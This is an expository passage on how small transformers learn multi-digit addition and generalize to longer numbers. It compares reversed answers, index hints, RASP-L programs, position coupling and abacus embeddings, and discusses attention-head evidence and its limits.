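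Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that at least some of what the reversed-output model learned was tied to particular columns, which fits its failure on two-digit numbers. They removed every training example with a 5 in the units place but kept 5s elsewhere. A model that applied one rule to all columns could have learned how to add a 5 from the other columns. The reversed-output model got only 66% of sums with a 5 in the units place right, compared with 77% for the plain-output model. Removing 5s from the tens place reduced accuracy less, to 94%.

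Other evidence on reversed addition is more indirect. After the sudden drop in loss, Gopalani and Hu's model attended mostly to the matching operand digits and less to preceding digits. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on abstract data before training them on arithmetic. Pretraining on a cellular automaton, in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours, helped with addition in fully reversed order. On most tasks the benefit of such pretraining came from the attention layers, but for reversed addition, transferring the MLP layers or the whole model worked better. That would make sense if the main thing to learn were a local rule. However, the reversed sums had ten digits and the plain ones five, so the tasks differed in more than digit order.

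The closest look at attention heads in both orders comes from multiplication. Qiu and colleagues trained one-layer models to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit, as in 57257 × 2 = 114514, or 415411 reversed. A one-column rule works here too, with a carry of up to 8. They varied the number of heads and measured accuracy in per cent, with plain addition for comparison:

| Heads | Addition, plain | Multiplication, plain | Multiplication, reversed |
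|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1 | 66.2 | 83.6 |
| 2 | 98.7 | 85.3 | 96.3 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 89.8 | 99.8 |
| 6 | 100 | 91.2 | 99.9 |

In the plain-output model with three heads, the heads move along the long number from left to right, one token apart, and together cover three neighbouring digits, much like the heads that Quirke and Barez found in one-layer addition. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the model fails when a carry comes from further away. In the reversed-output model, the heads also attend to answer digits already written, which can supply the carry however far away it began.

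A short lookahead hurts accuracy more in multiplication than in addition because the carry out of a column depends more often on the carry into it. When the multiplier is 7, the incoming carry can be anything from 0 to 6, and it affects the outgoing carry for 6 of the 10 possible digits. When two numbers are added, it does so for only one digit pair in ten. This would explain why extra heads brought accuracy on plain addition to 100% but left it at about 91% on plain multiplication.

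Qiu and colleagues then used mean ablation to find out what each of the three heads in the reversed-output model does. On problems that need only the basic product of two digits, ablating one head raised the loss to 5.6, while ablating either of the others raised it to at most 0.6. A second head mattered most for using a carry, where ablating it raised the loss to 7.8. The third mattered most for passing a carry on to a further column, where ablating it raised the loss to 6.2.

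The heads divide the tasks less cleanly than the paper suggests. It calls the effect of the other heads minor, but removing one of them in the two carry tasks raised the loss from almost zero to between 0.8 and 1.3. A loss of 1 means the model gives the correct digit a probability of about 37%. The researchers also chose three heads because that number separated the tasks most clearly in the attention maps. With fewer heads, several tasks shared one head, and with more, several heads did the same task. The paper infers from the attention maps and the higher accuracy that the model reads carries from its own output. Activation patching on the written digits would test this more directly.

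## Index hints: naming each digit's place in the text

Reversing the answer simplifies the carries, but the model still has to find the digits that belong together. Zhou and colleagues made this easier with index hints, which are extra tokens that stand in front of the digits and name their places. With hints, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes

a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2

The letter d marks the units, c the tens and b the hundreds. Zeros pad the two numbers to the same length and fill one extra place, a, in case the sum has an additional digit. With reversed output, the answer is d2c0b7a0.

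The model can now look digits up by their hints. To work out the tens digit, it writes the hint c, finds the c in each operand, and reads the 5 and the 4 that follow. It then adds them to the carry from the units and writes 0. The next hint is easy to choose because the letters always come in the same order. The same lookup works however far apart the matching digits are.

### Induction heads

This lookup resembles one that transformers often learn from ordinary text, in which an attention head called an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. Barez and colleagues explain that the induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes information about each token into the residual stream at the next position. In a0b6c5d3, the vector at the 5 would then also record that the previous token was c. After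 the model writes c in its answer, the induction head can find the 5 by searching for that record.

Adding with hints takes slightly more than this, because the model needs a digit from each operand and an MLP to combine them. The lookup should also require at least two layers. That fits a result from Cho and colleagues, whose one-layer models with index hints got almost none of their training sums right.

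No published study appears to have confirmed this circuit in a model trained to add with index hints. Ablation experiments support it in small attention-only models that continue repeated text, but Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether their trained models work this way.

The closest confirmed mechanism to the hint procedure comes from *Assign and Add* (2026), which studied a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. The model reads the values assigned to some variables and adds two of them modulo a fixed number. A modified induction head fetches the assigned values and passes them to an MLP, which adds them. The hint procedure follows the same sequence of steps, but also involves carries and multi-digit numbers.

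Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024) provide less direct evidence from longer sequences in *Your Context Is Not an Array*. Their main task was running parity, where the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. They put a random English word before each input bit and the same word before the matching output bit. With these words added, pretrained models fine-tuned on strings of 10 to 20 bits solved 60-bit strings perfectly.

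They also estimated how strongly each input token affected each output for 40-bit strings. Without the words, the outputs stopped depending on the correct input bit right after the 20th output. With them, each output still depended on the correct bit and the previous output. This shows that the lookup worked beyond the training length, but not which heads performed it.

### RASP-L and the length of a program

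Zhou and colleagues arrived at index hints by asking which procedures a transformer can represent simply. Their programming language, RASP-L, has no loops or branches, and each line fits into at most one transformer layer. A line can apply the same change to every token, combine two sequences token by token, or gather information from earlier positions as an attention head does. Values are small whole numbers. A program can compare positions or move one step forward or back, but it cannot halve a position or add two positions.

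They conjecture that a decoder-only transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution is simple, meaning that a short RASP-L program can express it.
- The training data are diverse enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

In their copying experiment, models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens, all different, copied strings of 50 perfectly. An induction head can copy such a string by finding the last token it wrote and reading the next one. With only two kinds of token, this lookup is ambiguous, so the model has to keep track of exact positions, and the models failed on longer strings. Digits also repeat, and index hints give the model unique tokens to search for.

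For addition, index hints remove the need for arithmetic on positions, which RASP-L forbids. As the RASP-L program for hinted addition reads each digit of the second operand, it finds the matching digit in the first operand and stores their total. All the column totals are ready when it reaches the equals sign, so each answer digit needs one lookup instead of two. A trained model might do the same, in which case its heads would not need to attend to the first operand while it writes the answer.

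Reversing the answer shortens the part of the program that handles carries. With reversed output, the one-column rule takes only three lines.

In plain order, the same job takes ten lines. The program has to find where each carry ends up before it has written the lower digits, and it does this by counting the columns that do not total 9, from left to right:

| | Extra place (a) | Hundreds (b) | Tens (c) | Units (d) |
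|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column total | 0 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Columns so far that do not total 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The units column produces a carry and has a count of 3, so the program looks for the first column with a count of 2. This is the hundreds column, so it receives a carry and becomes 7. The count does not change within a run of 9s, so the method skips a run of any length in one step. The program infers the carries for columns inside the run from the digits it has already written.

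### Testing the conjecture on addition

Zhou and colleagues trained six-layer transformers from random weights, with 20 runs for each training length. Without hints, models trained on up to 45 digits scored about 0% exact match on longer sums in every run. With hints, models using either answer order generalized to random 50-digit sums.

On 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chain, plain-order models did not generalize at all, while most reversed-output runs were perfect once the training sums went beyond 40 digits. The plain-order models had probably learned a shortcut that works for the short carry chains in random sums. When the researchers gave short and long carry chains equal weight in the training data, plain-order models also generalized to the hardest sums.

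These results fit the conjecture, but few results could contradict it. A program for plain-order addition exists, so a failure can be attributed either to the program being too long or to the data not being diverse enough, and the conjecture sets no threshold for either. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict how far a model will generalize or what kind of diversity it needs, and that finding the shortest program for a given training set is probably intractable.

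The conjecture also concerns only behaviour, so a model could generalize on tasks with short RASP-L programs without running anything like those programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) tested more directly whether models run such programs by converting small trained transformers into programs in a similar language. It automatically recovered simple programs from models that generalized to longer inputs on algorithmic and formal-language tasks.

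### Formal versions

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the idea into theorems about transformers with learned absolute position labels. The team, which included Hattie Zhou and Preetum Nakkiran, who co-wrote the original conjecture, proved that length generalization is possible for a broad family of problems. Their theory also predicted successes and failures across a range of tasks. However, *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) points out that such results are asymptotic. They guarantee that a learner will find the right solution once the training examples are long enough, but they don't specify how long that is.

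That paper and *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) looked for definite training lengths. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) obtained one for a restricted class of programs in C-RASP, a related formal language whose programs count symbols. If two programs in this class ever disagree, they disagree on some string whose length is at most exponential in their size. Examples of every string up to that length would therefore rule out every wrong program of that size.

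The exponential is unavoidable in the worst case. A program that accepts only the string of $n$ copies of the letter a needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to specify $n$, but distinguishing it from a program that accepts nothing requires testing that string, which has length $n$.

According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), nobody can compute such a bound for C-RASP in general. The paper still calls C-RASP the most predictive known account of length generalization. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves a similar result for transformers themselves. If two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they also agree on every longer input.

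These theorems say how much data would be enough to single out the right solution. They do not show that ordinary training finds it.

### From 40 digits to 100

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, by a different group led by Yongchao Zhou, pushed index hints much further. The researchers trained a 25-million-parameter, six-layer model on 30 million random sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. Their recipe has four ingredients:

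- Index hints in front of every digit.
- Reversed order for the operands as well as the answer, so that 653 + 49 = 702 becomes a3b5c6d0 + a9b4c0d0 = a2b0c7d0.
- FIRE, a method that adds a learned adjustment to each attention score, based on the distance between two tokens relative to the position of the later one.
- Randomized position labels, which increase through the text but skip numbers at random, so that even short training sums use labels as high as those in long test sums.

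Without index hints, none of the four position encodings the researchers compared generalized to longer sums. Two, including FIRE, performed poorly even on 40-digit sums. In a smaller experiment without hints, models trained on 10 digits often failed at 11 because they added digits next to the correct ones. Writing the matching operand digits side by side did not help, because the models then made the same kind of mistake in the answer.

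In plain order, FIRE still generalized somewhat, but accuracy declined beyond 60 digits. Randomized labels improved FIRE but made another method, KerpleLog, much worse.

Even with hints and reversed order, models with the three position encodings other than FIRE lost accuracy beyond about 60 digits. Position encoding should matter little if hints let the model find every digit by name. One possible reason it still mattered is that the lookup has a positional step. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a model has to find the right marker and then move to the token beside it. Models without FIRE also often failed to identify the start or end of the sum and finished the answer too early.

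Longer training sums helped more than larger models. Models trained on sums of up to 10 digits did not generalize to longer ones. Those trained on 20 digits generalized to 25, those trained on 30 generalized to 45, and those trained on 40 generalized to 100. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums and did better than one with 268 million.

All ten training runs reached nearly zero training loss and were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums differed widely, and two were close to zero. The researchers also combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the training data. Results varied considerably between orderings even with the same starting weights, although some starting weights did well with most orderings. Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated during training. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small,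 helped slightly, but no setting made the results reliable.

The 98% figure therefore shows what this recipe can achieve in its best run, not in a typical one. Fitting the training sums of up to 40 digits almost perfectly did not determine how a model performed at 100 digits, so the researchers could identify the best run only by testing on long sums.

The paper concludes that carries are not a major obstacle, because errors were about as common in sums with carries as in sums without. But its test sums were random, so almost none had long carry cascades. In the runs that generalized well, more than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit.

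### Why the first hint is random

In these experiments, the researchers took the hints for each sum from a random consecutive stretch of an ordered list of 102 symbols. The tens digit might therefore have the second symbol as its hint in one example and the sixtieth in the next.

If every sum started with the first symbol, training on 40 digits plus the extra place would use only the first 41. A 100-digit sum would need 60 untrained symbols, and the model would not have learned which symbol follows which. With random starts, short sums can train the whole list. Cho and colleagues used random starting position labels for the same reason, and Zhou and colleagues got a similar effect by packing several sums into one text and shifting it at random.

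Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested other markers in their parity experiments. When they numbered the bits 1, 2, 3 and so on in every example, models trained on up to 20 bits failed on longer strings, which contained unfamiliar numbers. A repeating cycle of ten colour names also failed, since each name then pointed to several bits. Random words that differed between input and output failed too, so the successful markers helped because they matched and not just because they made each bit unique.

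Even with random matching markers, the model did not learn a fully general lookup. Accuracy fell when the markers were English words in training and integers in the test, so the model still depended on the particular tokens it had learned. The markers also failed to help on parity when Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights. They suggest that a model learns to move from a marker to the token beside it during pretraining on text. But Zhou and colleagues did get models trained from random weights to generalize on parity with ordered hints. The two studies also used different output formats and position labels, so comparing them does not show whether the order of the hints made the difference.

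### Costs and successors

Index hints double the number of tokens in each number. Two 100-digit operands and their answer take 606 tokens instead of 303, not counting the plus and equals signs. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons roughly quadruples, and the model needs twice as many forward passes to write the answer. The list of symbols also limits how long the numbers can be. With 102 symbols and one extra place, the longest possible operand has 101 digits.

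The model has to write the answer's hints itself, and a wrong hint could send the next lookup to the wrong column. In the parity experiments, however, models did almost equally well whether they wrote the markers themselves or received them from outside. One marker for every three bits also worked about as well as one for every bit, though the benefit faded when markers were more than five bits apart.

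A more basic limitation is that the program that prepares the data has already aligned the operands by padding the numbers and labeling their digits. Success with hints shows that a model can follow these labels, not that it can align ordinary numbers. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) makes the related criticism that the whole recipe seems specific to addition and hard to transfer to other tasks.

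Later methods such as position coupling and abacus embeddings also mark which digits belong together, but they put the marks in the position labels instead of the text, which avoids the extra tokens. When Cho and colleagues compared position coupling with their own implementation of index hints, the models with hints did not generalize beyond 50 digits and failed completely at 70 digits or more.

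## Position coupling: one label for digits of the same place value

Index hints are written in the text to mark each digit's place value. Position coupling, a method from Cho and colleagues, puts the same information in the position labels that tokens already have. Digits of the same place value get the same label, so the model doesn't have to write hints.

The method starts by zero-padding the numbers and reversing the answer. If the labels for 653 + 049 = 2070 start at 6, which is an arbitrary choice, they are:

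| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The three units digits have the label 8, the three tens digits 7, and the three hundreds digits 6. The plus and equals signs get 9 because each follows a digit labelled 8. The answer's extra leading digit has no counterpart in the operands and gets the next label down, 5.

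To write the next answer digit, the model needs the operand digits labelled one lower than the current token. At the equals sign, labelled 9, it needs the two digits labelled 8, the 3 and the 9. Once it has written the 2, labelled 8, it needs the two digits labelled 7. This rule holds at every step and for numbers of any length, although the number of tokens between the current token and the digits it needs keeps changing.

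The model adds a learned vector for each label to the token's own vector, so a single vector encodes both the digit, such as 5, and its label, such as 7. With index hints, the digit and its label are at neighbouring positions, and the model must first connect them. During training, the labels start from a random number, as index hints do. The number of label vectors is fixed before training and limits how long the test sums can be.

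### An addition circuit with one layer

Cho and colleagues prove, by writing out the weights, that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can add numbers in this format. One head finds the two operand digits in the column the model is about to write. To determine the carry, the other head reads the two operand digits and the answer digit in the column the model has just finished.

Those three digits are enough to detect a carry. In every column, $a_i + b_i + c_i = s_i + 10c_{i+1}$, so

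$$a_i + b_i - s_i = 10c_{i+1} - c_i.$$

The result is 9 or 10 if the column produces a carry, and −1 or 0 if it does not. This is a numerical version of the carry test for reversed addition.

The MLP then combines the two heads' results into one number,

$$g = (a_i + b_i) + \frac{a_{i-1} + b_{i-1} - s_{i-1}}{10} + 0.21.$$

A carry adds 0.9 or 1 to the column's sum, and no carry adds −0.1 or 0. The constant 0.21 puts $g$ slightly above the correct total in all four cases. The MLP drops the fraction and any ten, which leaves the answer digit. For 653 + 049, the four passes are:

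| Current token (label) | = (9) | 2 (8) | 0 (7) | 7 (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the next column | 3 + 9 = 12 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 |
| Carry test on the last column | 0 | 3 + 9 − 2 = 10 | 5 + 4 − 0 = 9 | 6 + 0 − 7 = −1 |
| $g$ | 12.21 | 10.21 | 7.11 | 0.11 |
| Digit written | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Attention computes averages, so the construction needs a way to recover the sum. Each text begins with a dollar sign that counts as 0, and both heads always give it some weight. The column head divides its weight equally among the dollar sign and the two digits, then multiplies the average by 3. At the equals sign, the carry head attends only to the two symbols labelled 9 and the dollar sign, all of which count as 0, so no carry enters the units column. When the operands have no digits left, the column head puts all its weight on the dollar sign and returns 0.

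The operands can be very long because the construction writes each label as a string of $P$ values, each +1 or −1. There are $2^P$ such strings. The match score of a string with itself is $P$, and its score with any other string is at most $P - 2$, so a head can always tell the right label from the wrong ones. Each token needs one string for its own label and one for the next label up, plus 17 other numbers. With $d$ numbers per vector, the longest possible operand therefore has

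$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits. Two more dimensions roughly double the length. The heads also have to sharpen their attention slightly as the text grows, because many small weights on wrong tokens could add up to an error. The scaling factor that does this grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

The theorem covers what a network can represent, not what it learns in training. A trained model learns each label's vector separately instead of building it from a binary code. The formula allows about $2^{247}$ digits at the vector size of 512 used in the main one-layer experiments, but those models had labels for only 200 digits.

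### One layer without position labels

A companion result shows that a one-layer transformer with no position labels cannot solve addition. At the equals sign, each head weights the earlier tokens by their content alone, so rearranging them leaves the weighted average unchanged. The inputs 653+049= and 356+940= contain the same tokens and both end with the equals sign, so the network must give both the same answer, although the sums are 702 and 1296.

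Such a network can do no better than always choosing the most common sum for each collection of digits. Cho and colleagues calculated that this strategy would give an exact match of 33% for two-digit numbers, 6.2% for three-digit and about 0.1% for five-digit. Neither reversing the answer nor adding index hints removes this limit. The proof does not extend to deeper networks. In a decoder-only model, each position sees a different set of earlier tokens, so the first layer can pass some information about order to the next.

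### What trained models attend to

To see whether training would produce something like the construction, Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer, two-head model on sums of up to five digits and averaged its attention maps over 10,000 six-digit sums. One head attended from each position in the answer to the two operand digits of the next column, and the other attended to the three digits of the column just finished. The hand-built network has the same patterns, and the researchers conclude that the model learned to add digits without carries and to predict carries as two separate components.

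The maps are good evidence that the model finds digits by their labels, especially since the test sums were longer than any in training. The model also puts weight on the answer digit, which it would not need if it worked out carries by looking further down the operands.

However, the maps don't show how the model computes the carry. The carry head might send the three digits separately, and the MLP might have memorized which combinations produce a carry, without calculating anything like $a + b - s$. Averaging over 10,000 sums could also hide a head that behaves differently when a column totals 9. Activation patching could test whether the two heads have the proposed roles. If they do, replacing the carry head's output with its output from a sum that has a carry at that point should raise the next digit by 1, or turn a 9 into a 0, without changing the column head's contribution.

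The main length experiments used models with four heads, so the attention maps from two-head models do not show that the four-head models split the computation among their heads in the same way.

### How far trained models generalize

For the main experiments, Cho and colleagues trained one-layer, four-head models on a million sums, with eight runs for each training length. They counted a length as solved if the median exact match was above 95%. The results below stand beside those of the index-hint recipe that reached 100 digits, with its FIRE position encoding:

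| Longest training numbers | Index hints with FIRE, best run | Position coupling, median of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 |

The two values of 200 are the limit set by the number of labels, so the models might have handled longer sums with more labels. In a separate experiment with enough labels for longer sums, a one-layer model trained on up to 160 digits did well on 500-digit sums, while training on up to 40 or 80 digits was not enough.

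A median is a stricter measure than a best run, which makes the advantage over index hints more convincing. But the researchers chose which version of each model to test based on its loss on 200-digit sums, even though the models never trained on long sums. The results therefore do not show that someone with only short sums could have picked an equally good version.

In the direct comparison, the models with index hints failed beyond 50 digits. The researchers used their own implementation of the hints and trained on sums of up to 30 digits. They tried hints with random-start position labels and with no position labels, but not with FIRE. The result is close to the 45 digits that the stronger recipe reached after training on 30, so a weak implementation probably does not explain the gap. Exposure to high label numbers probably does not explain it either, because models with ordinary labels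 that started at a random number had also trained on all the labels, and they did not generalize well.

The test sums were random, so they rarely contained long carry cascades and do not show whether the trained models follow the one-column carry rule exactly.

Coupled labels also helped with rotary embeddings, a common method that encodes position by rotating the vectors attention compares. A 12-layer model that combined the two, trained on up to 40 digits, generalized much better up to 100 digits than one with ordinary rotary embeddings, which failed as soon as the sums exceeded the training length.

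### Padding, reversal and depth

One-layer models came close to perfect generalization only when Cho and colleagues padded the numbers with zeros and reversed either the answer or all the numbers. Without reversal, accuracy fell slightly even at the training lengths, which fits the earlier evidence that one layer is not enough to look ahead through a cascade of carries. Padding still helped somewhat without reversal.

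The hand-built circuit suggests why padding matters so much in a small model. A padding zero adds nothing to the sum but keeps the number of matching tokens constant. In the hundreds column of 653 + 049, the column head averages the dollar sign, the 6 and the 0, gets 2, and multiplies by 3 to recover 6. If the text has 49 instead of 049, the head averages only the dollar sign and the 6, gets 3, and multiplies by 3 to return 9. A network without padding needs some way to detect the missing digit.

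Six-layer models with eight heads did better than one-layer models when the format lacked padding or reversal, presumably because they could learn a more complicated procedure. But they did slightly worse when the format had both. In a separate comparison on padded, reversed sums, models with one to five layers performed about equally well, and six-layer models did slightly worse.

The researchers guess that deeper models learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths. A deeper network can represent everything a shallower one can, and the best six-layer runs were nearly perfect up to 200 digits, so the difference must come from what the models learn in training. However, models of all depths were trained with the same learning rate, which may have suited six layers less well, and nobody identified the supposed shortcut inside a model.

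### Adding many numbers

With more than two operands, matching labels creates a new difficulty. A model that adds 11 numbers has to read 11 matching digits for each answer digit, and a model trained on at most 10 numbers has never done that. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, solve this by having the model write a running total after each number. This kind of written working is called a scratchpad. For 57 + 48 + 96 = 201, the text is

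057+048+096=000>750>501>102

The running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201 are written with their digits reversed. Every token now has two labels. One gives the place value, as before, and the other counts the numbers in the text, so that each operand shares a label with the running total it must be added to. Each step adds two numbers, however many operands there are. To write the units digit of the last total, the model needs only the 6 of 096 and the 5 of 501.

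The researchers trained models on 2 to 10 operands of up to 10 digits and tested them on up to 30 operands of 30 digits. In the largest case the model has to write 1,023 tokens without a mistake, so to succeed 90% of the time it has to get about 99.99% of them right. Across all combinations of operand length and count, models with six layers and eight heads had a median exact match of at least 67.8%, and models with only two layers and two heads had at least 90%.

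The method needed both the scratchpad and the coupled labels. Models with only coupled labels gave almost no correct answers outside the training range, and models with only the scratchpad could barely add 13 numbers of 12 digits. Zero-padding mattered less than in the one-layer experiments on two numbers. Models trained without it were somewhat less accurate but still did reasonably well below 25 digits.

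Attention maps show that heads attend to fewer tokens at once with the scratchpad. In a six-layer model without a scratchpad or coupled labels, a head attended to 11 places at once when the sum had 11 operands. In a one-layer model with both, each head attended to at most one operand token and one scratchpad token for most steps. Cho and colleagues also construct a one-layer, four-head network that solves the task, using vectors whose size grows only with the logarithms of the length and the number of operands. Trained one-layer models with four heads also did well, but those with two heads failed on longer numbers.

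Accuracy showed no overall trend with the number of layers or heads, so these experiments give little support to the idea that extra depth leads to shortcuts. The researchers suspect that random variation in training caused the differences in accuracy.

A longer scratchpad with three labels per token extends the method to multiplication. The model first writes the product of one number with each digit of the other, then adds these products, shifting each by its place value. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, it multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with a median exact match of at least 78.55%.

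### Alignment by fixed spacing

An encoding can also align digits without shared labels. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, pad every number to a fixed length, such as 20 tokens, so that matching digits are always 21 tokens apart. A model with a relative position encoding, which gives attention a learned vector for each distance between tokens, can learn that distance from short sums and use it for long ones.

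Their models were encoder-only, so they had no earlier output to use. Models with relative positions, trained on sums of up to five digits, kept high accuracy on sums of up to nearly 50 digits. However, accuracy fluctuated during training, and the researchers used a small set of longer sums to choose which version to test. With ordinary absolute labels, accuracy dropped sharply at six digits.

The remaining errors came mainly from carry cascades, in which a carry passes through consecutive columns that each total 9. Accuracy fell as cascades got longer, but hardly changed with the number of consecutive columns that each produced their own carry. Fixed spacing had aligned the digits, but the models still had trouble looking ahead across columns for incoming carries. Including more long cascades in the five-digit training sums improved accuracy on 40-digit sums with cascades longer than any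 in training. Training on an equal mix of ordinary sums and sums balanced by cascade length gave the best accuracy at most cascade lengths.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to align digits from data alone. They kept absolute labels but added shifted copies of the training sums, made by appending the same number of zeros to both operands. The model learned the shifted sums almost perfectly but still failed on longer ones. On 10-digit sums, most of its mistakes were in the units digit, which it could add correctly in short sums. In training, the low positions had held zeros whenever the high positions were filled, and the model had apparently learned to rely on that.

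A proof for a simplified one-layer attention model trained on a regression task supports this. In that model, relative positions lead to length generalization, while absolute labels fail even with shifted data. Neither result rules out the possibility that some training data could teach alignment. The shifted examples had an obvious flaw, since they never placed nonzero digits in both the high and low positions of the same number.

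### How much the designer does

Position coupling is open to the same objection as index hints, which is that the designer, rather than the model, solves the alignment problem. The model only has to learn to attend to tokens whose label is one lower. Cho and colleagues describe the method as a way to build known structure into a transformer and leave the automatic discovery of suitable labels to future work.

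The objection is largely right for addition, so generalizing from 30 digits to 200 is weak evidence that a model understands addition. It is stronger evidence about why models fail on longer numbers. One layer is enough when the columns are marked, so the column arithmetic itself cannot be what makes ordinary formats difficult.

When multiplying by a two-digit number, the model has to learn more of the alignment itself. A middle digit of the product depends on both digits of the multiplier and several digits of the long number, but it shares its label with at most two digits in the question. The model must therefore learn which neighbouring labels to combine. One-layer models could not learn this even at the training lengths. With two or more layers, models trained on numbers of up to 40 digits generalized to about 90 digits.

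The designer still has to choose those coordinates for each task. Addition, multiplication and sums of many numbers each use different labelling rules, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge in their work on many operands that the choice relies heavily on intuition. The method also requires software that recognizes the numbers. Sabbaghi and colleagues show that encoding place value can work in mixed text. They placed up to 20 random tokens before, between and after the operands, reserved some attention heads for arithmetic, and based those heads' position information on place value. The models generalized about as well as they did without the random tokens, but the encoding still identified the digits and their places.

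## Abacus embeddings and what position labels leave unsolved

Abacus embeddings do a similar job to coupled labels but follow a simpler rule. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, label each digit by counting from the start of its own number, and the model learns a vector for each label. They write every number in reversed order, so the count also gives the place value. For 653 + 49 = 702, the tokens and labels are:

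| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Abacus embeddings label a number's digits by counting up from the units digit. In testing, the count always starts at 1, so units digits have the label 1, tens digits 2 and hundreds digits 3. In training, it starts at a random number, normally between 1 and 100, which is the same for every number in a batch. If it starts at 40, the 6, 5 and 3 in 356 have the labels 40, 41 and 42.

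The two methods differ in these details:

| | Position coupling | Abacus embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | Plain order | Reversed order |
| Answer | Reversed order | Reversed order |
| Padding | Zeros, including an extra place in the answer | None |
| Plus and equals signs | The label next to that of the units digits | 0 |
| Labels along the answer | Fall by one per digit | Rise by one per digit |

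With coupled labels, the digits the model needs are one label below the current token, even at the equals sign. With abacus embeddings, they are one label above the last digit written, except at the first step. The equals sign has the label 0 whatever the starting number, so during training the model has to find the units digits another way, such as by looking for the first digit of each number.

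Without padding, the model must also detect when a number has no digit in a given place. In the example above, the 6 is the only operand digit labeled 3 because the other number has no hundreds digit. The one-layer circuit that Cho and colleagues built by hand relied on a padding zero in such places.

### From 20 digits to 100

McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer models with about 122 million parameters on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. Each model trained for one day on a single graphics card. They tested every combination of operand lengths up to 100 digits, with 100 sums for each, and averaged the reported scores over three models. On sums beyond the training lengths, models with abacus embeddings and no other change got 92.9% of the answers exactly right.

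Models with Abacus embeddings did better than models using NoPE or FIRE, which had given the best results on reversed addition in earlier work. NoPE (no positional encoding) omits position labels, but a decoder-only model can still recover the order of tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far, the start token gets a weight of $1/t$ at position $t$, which reveals the position.

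Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that the first layer of a causal transformer with no position encoding (NoPE) can recover token positions, and that later layers can use them to compute distances between tokens. They compared NoPE with four position encodings on ten tasks, training on lengths up to 20 and testing on lengths up to 40, and NoPE ranked best overall. However, *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports that a NoPE language model with 1.1 billion parameters still made worse predictions beyond its training length.

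FIRE, which the 40-to-100-digit recipe with index hints also used, comes from Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*. When the token at position $i$ attends to an earlier one at position $j$, FIRE adds the following amount to the attention score:

$$b(i,j) = f\left(\frac{\log(c(i-j)+1)}{\log(c\max(L,i)+1)}\right).$$

Here $f$ is a small learned network, and $c$ and $L$ are learned numbers. The fraction passed to $f$ always lies between 0 and 1, however long the text is.

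But the fractions for neighbouring digits get closer together as the sum gets longer. In a sum of two 20-digit numbers, the equals sign is the 42nd token, and the units and tens digits of the second number are 20 and 19 tokens before it. Leaving out the logarithms for simplicity, the fractions are 20/42 and 19/42, or 0.476 and 0.452. With 100-digit numbers, they are 100/202 and 99/202, or 0.495 and 0.490, so the gap is about five times smaller. Abacus labels do not get closer together in this way, which could explain their advantage, although McLeish and colleagues did not test this.

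One experiment tested alignment without carrying. The model received two strings of 0s, one of which contained a single 1, and had to copy the longer string with the 1 in the same place. For example, 001 and 00000 give 00100. Models with abacus embeddings generalized further than the others, which supports the view that the labels help with alignment. But matching labels only show where a digit belongs, and the model still has to determine when to stop. The abacus models scored lower on this task than on addition, mainly because they wrote one zero too many or too few.

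### Input injection and looped layers

Two changes to the network improved the results further. One is input injection, which adds the original token and label vectors to the input of every layer, so later layers have direct access to them. It reduced the errors of abacus models by about half.

Looping means running the same layers several times in one forward pass. The best of the 16-step designs ran eight different layers twice. It made half as many errors as a model with 16 different layers and input injection, and had only 64 million parameters. With both looping and input injection, accuracy beyond the training lengths rose to as much as 99.1%.

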